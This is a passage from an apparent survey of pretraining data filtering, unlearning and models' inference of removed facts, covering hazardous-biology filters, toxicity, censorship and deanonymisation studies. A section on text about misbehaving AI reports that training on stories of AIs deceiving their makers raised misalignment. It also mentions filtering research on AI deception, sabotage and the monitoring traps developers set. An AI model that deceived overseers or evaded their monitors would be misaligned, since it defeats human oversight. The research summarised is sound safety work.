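Ahmed and colleagues argue that censorship is still the best explanation, because differences were more common on sensitive subjects than on the nouns. They accept that culture and the amount of training text in each script could also contribute. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. It attributes Western models' poorer Chinese-language answers about Taiwan to training data aligned with the Communist Party, but the only model with a statistically significant gap between languages was DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

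Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them word for word, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. Newer models complete such phrases substantially more often. In another test, nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other subjects.

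Chinese speakers might write more favourably about China even without state control, so Waight and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they chose the training text themselves. They continued pre-training Llama 2, an open-weight model, on three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made its answers more favourable, but by less.

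The scripted and unscripted news articles covered the same events, so the difference must come from how they were written. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to questions in Traditional Chinese. Because answers in Traditional Chinese also show mainland influence, comparing them with answers in Simplified Chinese, as Ahmed and colleagues did, may understate that influence.

Even this experiment measured only the effect of training a model on more state-approved text. Censorship also removes critical text, which could have quite a different effect. Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese before the experiment, so a few thousand articles could easily change its answers. Deleting a few thousand critical articles from a much larger corpus might change very little if other documents contained the same facts, or a great deal if none did.

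## Experiments with filtered training data

Comparing models trained with and without a piece of text is expensive because each model must be trained from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained the models for *Deep Ignorance* (2025) under a computing contract worth $476,000, and the models were still weaker than other public models of the same size.

### Removing hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model with no useful knowledge of biological weapons that was otherwise normal. They used a harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material, targeting the background knowledge of virology and genetics that a weapon maker would need first. Other researchers had already collected 24,453 scientific papers containing such knowledge and 66,360 on general biology.

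The first stage of the filter was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had picked out of the hazardous papers. It flagged a document only if it contained at least two of the terms, whereas C4's filter removed a page for a single rude word. The blocklist flagged about 8.4% of the 410 million documents.

In the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checked the documents flagged in the first stage and returned some of them to the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues set a very cautious threshold, removing a document if any part scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

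Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific text. Training for the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same total, so differences between the models can't be due to shorter training.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25%. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. They also made a second version in which the model never saw the four answers together, and they calculated which one the model assigned the highest probability.

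| Filter | Documents removed, main stage and final stage | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist only | 8.4% and 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the final stage | 8.4% and 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the model rated each answer separately, filtering lowered its score to about chance. On the multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model beat chance by 18 points, and the better filter removed only half of that lead. Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, because even the trimmed set of questions could contain clues. Extra practice on about 99,000 multiple-choice items raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by the same two points, so unfamiliarity with the format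 doesn't explain the drop.

General knowledge hardly changed when the classifier was part of the filter. The average score on four general tests rose from 56.1% to 57.9%, but nearly all of the gain came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Scores on that test also rose by eight to ten points after the multiple-choice practice, so the test is too unstable to show that filtering improved the model.

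The test of whether the model kept its knowledge of harmless biology used school and college questions. It excluded virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the material being filtered out, so it did not cover the subjects where collateral loss was most likely.

When the researchers later trained the filtered models on the removed subject, the models learned it much more slowly than models whose safeguards had been added after training.

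Anthropic found a smaller effect in a similar experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They then trained pairs of models, with and without the filter, on equal numbers of documents. Filtering lowered the score on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each plus or minus 0.4 points. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the score above chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model knew little about weapons, so the experiment could not show how well the filter would work on a more knowledgeable model.

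Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop in performance at the chosen threshold. When the filter was too aggressive, performance fell mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in tests without filtering training data effectively. They compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model, and a large model following written instructions did best. But when they combined it with a smaller classifier to filter the real corpus, the model trained on the result scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

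### Documents removed by mistake

O'Brien and colleagues published random samples of what their two-stage filter removed. Some were close to the target subject, such as papers on hepatitis B and on infection as a cause of Crohn's disease. Others were far from it, including a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short, a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, and a discussion among programmers about how to stop people from copying their code. The filter also removed French translation exercises, one of them about drought, perhaps because the classifier was trained only on English.

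They did not measure the blocklist's precision on the real corpus, but another of their filters allows a rough estimate. It removed only the flagged documents that the classifier scored above 0.5, which made up 0.94% of the main corpus, while the blocklist alone removed 8.42%. If the classifier judged every flagged document correctly, about one in nine of the documents the blocklist removed was a real target.

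EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the work, also published a shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*. In it, the researchers write that they were surprised by how few drawbacks filtering had, and that they came to think removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

Repetition probably explains much of their result. When Le Breton cut a passage from the *Encyclopédie*, no other article contained the same words. A corpus of 410 million documents has many reports on oil prices, so a model can still learn about them after some are removed. The loss would be greater for a fact that appears in only a few documents. General tests would probably miss that loss because they cover widely known facts and have no questions on topics such as cancelled basketball tournaments.

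### Supplying the missing text

Filtering kept facts out of the models, but the models could still use those facts when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions that could be answered from the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

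A model that can search the web may therefore find what its developer removed, if the material is online. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this can also be useful to a company that controls access to its model. The company could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of the removed material only for trusted users.

The researchers also tried replacing the hazardous papers with false versions written by a language model. One set had plausible errors that a non-expert would miss, and the other had nonsense built from school-level cell biology. They mixed the false papers into the final stage of training, expecting them to protect the model better than filtering alone.

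On the multiple-choice test, the false papers made the model slightly slower to learn the real subject later, but on other tests they often raised its score. O'Brien and colleagues think that text resembling biology may have helped the model guess. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately failed to give the model a coherent set of false beliefs. By contrast, later printers of the Talmud repeated Marino's false substitute sentence for centuries.

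### Cutting passages instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents also discards their other content, and it misses targeted content in documents that look harmless. The developers of GPT-2, an early language model, found that it had learned some French from phrases quoted in the English pages they trained it on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore tested a filter that removes individual tokens. This is closer to expurgating a book than document filtering is, because the rest of each page stays.

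The experiments used two methods. In the first, called loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted words as context for the rest of the page, but training never adjusts its weights to predict them. The second replaces each unwanted token with a marker, which hides the text from the model but shows where it was removed, like a black bar in a government file.

Rathi and Radford's models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show any dangerous ability that a filter could remove, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove it while keeping biology, the subject closest to it. The test was demanding because medicine is large and shares much of its vocabulary with biology.

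A program that labels single words needs context, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. To label a sample of text, Rathi and Radford first picked out about 600 internal signals of a larger language model that respond to medical content. They marked a word as medical if it strongly triggered at least two of these signals, then extended the label to neighbouring words with a weaker response, so that the filter would remove a whole phrase about inserting a catheter and not just the word "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on this sample and ran it over the full corpus. The classifier labels each word using the words on both sides of it.

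In one comparison, researchers trained models with 521 million weights on text from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than removing whole documents did. After either kind of filtering, the largest models scored at about the level of guessing on two medical examinations. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no effect on their scores in other sciences or the humanities.

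The filters had more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford measured this by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest models, it would need about one 7,000th of the computation used to train the filtered model with token removal, and about one 30th with document filtering.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. The researchers increased the amount of text in step with model size, so computation grew roughly with the square of the size, and their smallest model would have needed about 1/870 of the computation of their largest. A ratio of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending the trend well below the smallest model. Even so, token removal clearly had the larger effect, and the gap widened with model size.

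In these experiments, the filter was very sensitive to labelling errors. The best classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens, and deliberately adding more errors quickly made the filter less effective. A poor classifier could still work if it removed far more text, but the models then did worse on everything else too. Larger models partly made up for this loss because they could learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text.

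Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with size may reverse, because a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter. Their largest model is far smaller than the ones companies now sell, and the model O'Brien and colleagues tested, at 6.9 billion weights, is also too small to settle the question.

### Invented answers

A filtered model that admitted ignorance would be safer than one that made things up, especially in medicine. Most of these experiments can't show which a model does, because they use multiple-choice questions that don't include "I don't know" as an option.

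Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat and asked them common health questions. Another language model judged the answers for relevance, coherence and correctness. Token filtering made the answers at least ten times less correct, and the printed examples contain made-up answers rather than admissions of ignorance. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Others were fluent but false, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of heart disease.

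The judge did not count admissions of ignorance, so the results don't show how often the models invented an answer. Small unfiltered models also make things up, and the chat training may have encouraged this by teaching the models to give helpful-looking answers whether or not they knew the subject. The fluent answers are more worrying because, like silent cuts, they are hard to notice.

Rathi and Radford also trained the same models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

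They think that refusal was easier to learn after token removal because the model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why the filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to discuss one and refuse the other would have trouble.

### Removing toxic text

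Filters against insults, obscenity and hate have had worse side effects. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion weights on differently selected text. They scored documents with Perspective, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, and removed documents that scored above various thresholds. The table gives the average change in performance on question-answering tasks, most of them unrelated to toxicity, for models trained on C4 without its blocklist.

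| Text removed | Share removed | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic | 2% | +0.2 |
| Most toxic | 14% | −1.2 |
| Most toxic | 24% | −2.0 |
| Most toxic | 39% | −2.7 |
| Least toxic | 8% | +1.7 |
| Lowest quality | 9% | +2.5 |
| Lowest quality | 54% | +0.7 |

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the losses may come from having less text to learn from. But smaller datasets probably don't explain all of the losses, because the last row shows that models did slightly better after a quality filter removed more than half of their training text.

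The kind of text the toxicity filter removed is a better explanation. Documents with high toxicity scores were, on average, better written than those with low scores, and in a second corpus, the Pile, books were the most toxic category. When Longpre and colleagues trained another model without the Pile's books, which made up 7% of the text, it produced less toxic language, but its question answering score fell by 2.7. A filter that treats profanity and sexual content as toxic will remove a good deal of literature, as the Bowdlers did.

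Toxicity filtering also made models worse at recognising toxic language. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least of it but were the worst at identifying it. The best performance on every identification test came from training on a corpus from which the researchers had removed the documents that were least toxic. This matters to online platforms, which use such models to find abusive posts.

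Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argued that including some toxic text in the training data can make the finished model less toxic. They trained models of about a billion weights on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for its abuse, varying the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the text. They then tried to make each model less toxic and scored its output with Perspective.

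In one correction, called steering, researchers find a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that tracks toxicity, then shift the activations the opposite way as the model generates text. The table compares toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one set of prompts.

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
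| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding 4chan posts to the training data made the uncorrected model worse and every corrected model better, though training on example answers hardly helped with or without the posts. The benefit of steering began to shrink when the posts made up more than 10% of the data.

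Strong steering achieved the score of 2.6 but badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Its average loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, compared with a rise from 2.60 to 2.88 for the model trained on C4 alone. The results with weak steering better support adding toxic text, because loss rose only to 2.65 and toxicity still fell below that of the C4-only model with strong steering. On a second set of prompts, however, the C4-only model with strong steering did better.

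Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so some must share. If each concept *i* has a direction *v*ᵢ of length 1, its entanglement is

*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*.

An entanglement of 0 means that a concept has its own direction, and 1 means that it can't be separated from another concept. When *N* concepts share *M* dimensions and *N* is larger than *M*, the highest entanglement among them is at least √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)). In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, this limit is about 0.43.

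The researchers trained the toy model many times, varying how often one group of concepts appeared. The group's entanglement was high when examples were rare and fell as examples were added. If toxicity behaves in the same way, a model trained on little toxic text will store toxicity mixed up with harmless concepts, and steering the model away from toxicity will disturb those concepts too. In the full-sized models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activations detected toxicity better after the models were trained on 4chan, but only by about one percentage point on average. That seems a small change to account for such a large difference in steering.

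Li and colleagues also did not test the choice that most developers face, which is how much abuse to remove from ordinary web pages. They added an extreme forum to text that was already clean. Ordinary web pages might already contain enough abuse to make correction easy.

### Facts and attitudes

Filtering worked for biology but had disappointing results for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because filtering can remove precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents, but not a general tendency, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. Rudeness doesn't require special facts. The words for it appear throughout the corpus in harmless sentences, and a user can show the model how to combine them. Thomas Bowdler had a similar difficulty with *Measure for Measure*, because its offensive matter was in the plot as well as the wording.

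O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining* by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), who had filtered out toxic and harmful text and rewritten some unsafe material to put it in context. They compared a model trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text, both with 1.7 billion weights. The model trained on filtered text was only slightly harder to retrain into obeying harmful requests, and it was considerably easier to mislead with a few examples of obedience in the prompt.

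That fits their explanation, but the models were small and differed from the biology models in size and training as well as in what the filter had removed. A cleaner test would train one model on a corpus with a body of facts removed and another on the same corpus with an attitude removed, then attack both in the same way.

The two sets of results also conflict less than they first appear to, because in both, filtering reduced the models' knowledge of the removed material. Longpre's filtered models were worse at recognising insults, and O'Brien's were worse at virology. That loss was the aim in biology, but it is a drawback with toxicity, because developers want a model that can recognise insults well enough to avoid and report them. A developer who wanted a model to screen dangerous biology requests might have the same problem after filtering out facts, although Rathi and Radford's results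 suggest that a model can recognise a whole forbidden subject with very little knowledge of it.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Language models also learn from what people write about AI, including many stories and warnings about machines that deceive or attack their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave the same way. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with varying amounts of discussion about AI, including synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly or well.

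Adding documents about badly behaved AI noticeably increased bad behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, cutting the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

The fall to 9% came from adding text, so it doesn't show what removing the existing stories would achieve. It suggests that, for attitudes, supplying good examples may work better than deleting bad ones. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that filters are poorly suited to tendencies. Yang and Roberts found a similar pattern in Baidu Baike, where the approving articles had a clearer effect than the missing ones.

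Some text about AI is closer to factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe effective ways for an AI system to deceive or sabotage, and Rathi and Radford suggest removing information about how developers monitor models and set traps for them. A model that had never read about a particular trap might be less likely to avoid it. Filtering could help if it works on such facts as it did on virology. However, the filtered model would know less about AI safety, which would make it less useful to researchers in that field, and supplying the papers in a prompt would probably undo the protection.

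## Experiments on inferring what was removed

A filter can delete every statement of a fact and still leave clues to it in other documents. Howard Morland pieced together much of the hydrogen bomb secret from scattered sources, and a language model might similarly infer a fact that its developer removed. The clues may be spread through the model's training data or contained in a document that someone gives it to read.

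### The unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine clues from its training data. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further training (fine-tuning) on distances and directions between known cities and code-named places such as "City 50337". The hidden places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour.

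A person with a globe could find the place from three accurate distances. One distance puts it on a circle around a known city, a second circle crosses the first at two points at most, and a third usually shows which point is right. GPT-3.5 was trained on 5,045 examples for each place, but one at a time, and the researchers had added small errors to the distances.

They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without letting it write out any reasoning first. It named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten trained copies. It could also use the answer when asked which food was common in the hidden city, giving the correct food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

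A model might answer correctly by luck, so the researchers also counted how often it gave the same answer when asked about a different code name. A model that named one of the five cities at random would be right about 20% of the time. GPT-3.5 beat the baselines on all five tasks, though sometimes only slightly.

| Training examples | What the model had to work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
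| Distances to a hidden city | Which city it was | Right 56% of the time |
| Single flips of a biased coin | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 trained models leaned towards the right one of two close values |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with code names | The definition of each function | Defined most of the simple ones, but struggled when a function both multiplied and added |
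| Inputs and outputs of two functions without names | Which two of five functions they were | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value a probability of 80%, where guessing would give 50% |

The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. The two biases were 70% and 80% heads. Telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no single training example could have revealed the answer.

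GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks the researchers gave to both, but the researchers still called the ability unreliable. They thought models of the time were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake, because the inferences needed there would be much more complex.

The task in the experiment was also easier than recovering a censored fact. Every training example was about the hidden places, whereas clues to a deleted fact would be scattered among millions of unrelated documents. GPT-3.5 had also already been trained on many texts about Paris, so it only had to match a code name to that city. If a developer had removed every mention of Paris from the corpus, the model might have learned where City 50337 was, but it would have been much less likely to produce correct answers about what people ate there.

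### Later experiments

Later experiments used different tasks, so they don't clearly show whether newer models are better at this. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, but not on examples of their answers. Pangolin answered only in German, Albatross gave wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words beginning with vowels. The researchers then showed each model some answers in one chatbot's style, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

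GPT-4o could identify Pangolin but did poorly on the other two, and GPT-4o mini did poorly on all three. GPT-4o became less likely to answer "Axolotl" after seeing responses full of vowels. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, so they often identified the pattern in the responses but failed to connect it with what they had learned in training.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something broader than its examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which models trained only to choose risky options could describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites another in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act as if it came from the nineteenth century. These results matter less for precise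 information such as a laboratory procedure, because taking on the right attitude or historical period doesn't supply the missing steps.

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to recovering such a procedure. They chose 20 well-known algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. Training new models on a corpus without each one would have cost too much, so they used unlearning to stop three existing models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from recalling each algorithm. They then gave the models programming problems that required a solution about as fast as the missing algorithm, and let them test their code and try again.

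Without hints, the three models succeeded in 30%, 7% and 35% of attempts on average. For nine of the 20 algorithms, each model failed in all 128 of its attempts. The models usually found the simple algorithms, such as a quick way to find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, but never found Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. When the researchers explained each algorithm step by step, the averages rose to 73%, 47% and 73%.

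Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates without hints as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent, because unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm. Setting a target speed also revealed that a faster method existed, which its original inventor could not have known. But unlearning could also have made the models appear less capable than they were, because it rewarded them for not revealing the algorithm. This may have made them less likely to use the idea when they came across it. The researchers kept the programming problems out of the unlearning data to reduce this risk. The models did better with hints, which suggests that they could still write the code, though a step-by-step explanation also provides most of the answer.

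### Knowledge missing from a whole corpus

No published experiment seems to have shown a model reconstructing a particular fact that developers had removed from a full training corpus. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to testing this with small models trained on filtered data. The models were trained on plenty of other science but still scored at about chance on one version of the biology test, which suggests that reconstruction doesn't happen easily. However, the filter also removed harmless virology, which may have contained the best clues.

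*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains why even a perfect filter does not guarantee tamper resistance. It treats training as a channel that carries information from the harmful documents, *D*, to the model's weights, *Θ*. If the filter removes all of *D*, the mutual information *I*(*D*; *Θ*) is zero, so the weights reveal nothing about what those particular documents contained. But the model may still be able to do the harmful task, because safe documents can teach the same principles.

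Developers can also remove neighbouring subjects, but this causes more collateral loss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes models trained on Wikipedia with two filters. One removed the text labelled as biology, 3.7% of the total. The other also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, because text on those subjects was the most likely to contain biology.

The same difficulty arises when developers try to make a finished model forget one fact. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if a given set of rules cannot be used to deduce it from the facts the model still knows. Suppose a model has to forget that Ana is Ben's mother, but still knows that Carl is Ben's father and that Ana is Carl's wife. If the rules include the inference that a father's wife is the mother, the model must also forget one of those two facts. *Making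 LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that widely used tests of unlearning overlook this kind of deduction.

Facts with many connections to other knowledge aren't always easier to recover. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025), models recalled well-connected facts more often before unlearning, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning by a form of gradient ascent, they recalled those facts slightly less often than others.

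Models trained only on old text could provide a cleaner test of inference from a whole corpus. Researchers could ask such a model to work out a later scientific discovery from the evidence available at the time. The largest of these models, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, according to its developers' announcement, *Introducing talkie*. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1930 is no substitute because this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes.

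The hard part is making sure nothing modern got into the corpus. Talkie's developers avoided using recent AI models to read scanned pages, because such models can insert modern facts into old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff date counts as a sign of leakage, which is reasonable for a battle or an election that nobody could have deduced in advance. But a correct answer about a scientific discovery could come from either leakage or inference, and researchers would have to search the corpus to find out which.

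### People in anonymised text

Models are much better at inferring what was removed when the clues are in a document they are given. Most of the evidence comes from privacy studies in which researchers remove names from a text and test whether a model can still identify the person.

Early results were reassuring. For *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus worked with Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which anonymises its published rulings. They tested several models on 7,673 rulings, and the models correctly identified only one person. They also tested seven rulings in which they had already identified the person from newspapers. No model identified any of the seven from its training alone, but GPT-4 identified five when given relevant news articles.

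Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the researchers had chosen them because identification was possible. But the contrast suggests that the rulings were protected mainly by the effort of finding the right articles, and models can now do that search. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited the Swiss study for the view that the risk was low. Research published the following year makes that view hard to apply to anonymised text in general.

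For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names, and removed the names and other direct identifiers. Models with web access correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and when the models gave a name, it was right about 90% of the time. The researchers warn that these people were much easier to identify than most users of anonymous accounts, because they had never tried to hide their identities. They also argue that models mainly reduce the work of identifying people, since a skilled investigator could use the same clues but would need hours for each person.

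In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) measured how much protection common safeguards gave. They created 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they knew who each interview was based on. The best models identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% even without web access, by matching the interviews to information memorized during training.

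Removing names and other named entities from the interviews did little to prevent identification. In a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, at least one model still identified 85.3% after this masking, though the rate for any single model would be lower. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the average accuracy, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Unlike readers who had only Salviati's *Decameron* and were misled by its false details, these models could compare the altered interview with other sources.

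Telling the models to protect privacy reduced correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search.

These rates depend heavily on who is in the sample. Wen and Li's subjects had publicised themselves online. The researchers could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%) of the 1,250 real anonymised interviews they examined. The true number may be higher, because nobody outside the company that released the interviews could check the rest.

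In *Beyond PII* (2025), Wang, Taft and colleagues asked 240 people which personal attributes, such as age, occupation or place of birth, a model could infer from short texts. They did little better than chance. When they learned the answer and rewrote the text to hide it, they succeeded only 28% of the time. A specialised privacy tool did worse and ChatGPT did better. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective approach because different words can carry the same clue. Making the text vaguer worked better.

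### The same facts in training and in view

These rates alone can't show that models infer more from a text in view than from training, because identifying a person and reconstructing a deleted fact are different tasks. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its prompt or through finetuning.

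In one test, the model was given facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*, and had to choose the director's name from four options. When all the facts were in its prompt, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to choose names that had appeared as answers in training.

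The gap was smaller on other tests, and only slight when the model had to draw conclusions about a category from a single fact, which it did poorly either way. Fine-tuning also worked better when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge, as most facts in a real corpus do. When the researchers had a model write out inferences from the documents and added these to the training data, fine-tuning often did as well as having the documents in context, or better. The web contains many inferences of this kind, so a removed fact is easier to recover when the filter leaves in the conclusions people drew from it than when it removes those too.

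Treutlein and colleagues had found the opposite. GPT-3.5 did better after fine-tuning than when given examples in its prompt, and from the prompt alone it essentially failed to identify the hidden cities. But the prompt contained at most 200 examples, compared with thousands in training, and the model could not reason in writing.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) offers a way to interpret this result. It proves that when all the documents fit in view and the model retains them,

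gain from fine-tuning − gain from reading ≤ information in view that the model fails to use.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 doesn't exactly meet this condition, because the model saw fewer examples in its prompt than in training. But 200 distances are far more than anyone needs to identify Paris, so the model probably failed because it used them badly. Training may still have an advantage for patterns spread over more documents than a model can read at once.

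Inference from a text in view is therefore still much better established than inference during training, but the two are harder to separate in models that reason in writing. Such a model can recall separate facts from training, write them down and then reason from what it has written. Zhao and colleagues' models included two versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model. The one trained to reason at length recovered algorithms in 30% of attempts, and the other in 7%. The reasoning version was probably better at programming to begin with, which would explain part of the gap. But Treutlein and colleagues' 56% came from a model that had to answer at once, so a model with time to reason might infer more.

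## Suppressing content in finished models and their outputs

Filtering a corpus can't remove unwanted content from a model that has already been trained, and training a replacement takes a lot of computing time. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 took more than 184,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the content of the Harry Potter novels from this model with about one more hour of GPU time.

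### Replacing the names in Harry Potter

"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" reports that gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training update, worked poorly. If Harry introduces himself in the text, penalising the model for predicting "Harry" after "my name is" mostly damages its understanding of that phrase. Penalising "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend makes the model switch to "Hermione".

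Eldan and Russinovich instead trained the model to predict the words that a model that had not been trained on the books might predict. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the novels and suggest ordinary replacements. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Harry became "Jon". They ran the reworded text through Llama 2, recorded its predictions, and trained it to make similar predictions when given the original text.

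They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books. If this copy favoured a word much more than the ordinary model did, the word probably came from the novels. For each possible next token, they calculated

target score = *b* − 5 × max(0, *r* − *b*)

where *b* is the ordinary model's score for the token after the reworded text, and *r* is the second copy's score after the original text. In an invented example, Harry walks into class and sees someone. If "Ron" has *b* = 6 and *r* = 9, its target score is −9. If "Sarah" has *b* = 5 and *r* = 4, its score stays at 5, so the model learns to predict "Sarah".

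Replacing names made the model's answers inconsistent about who was who. The model read the original text but learned to predict the replacements, so it was in effect learning sentences such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'". Salviati had kept his substitutions consistent throughout a story, but this program handled each prediction separately. Eldan and Russinovich reduced the problem by ignoring repeated appearances of a name within a block of text and making its replacement less likely once the original name had appeared.

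They tested the result with 300 prompts designed to bring out knowledge of the books. A detail found only in the novels counted five times as much towards the model's familiarity score as general talk of wizards and magic. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The table gives some of the model's answers.

| Prompt | Original model | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Harry Potter? | The hero of J.K. Rowling's novels | An actor from Britain who also writes and directs |
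| Harry's two closest friends are | Ron and Hermione | A dragon and a cat that can talk |
| Ron and Hermione went | To the Gryffindor common room | To the park to play basketball |
| Name some famous fictional schools | Hogwarts, from the Harry Potter series | Hogwarts, from the "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough |
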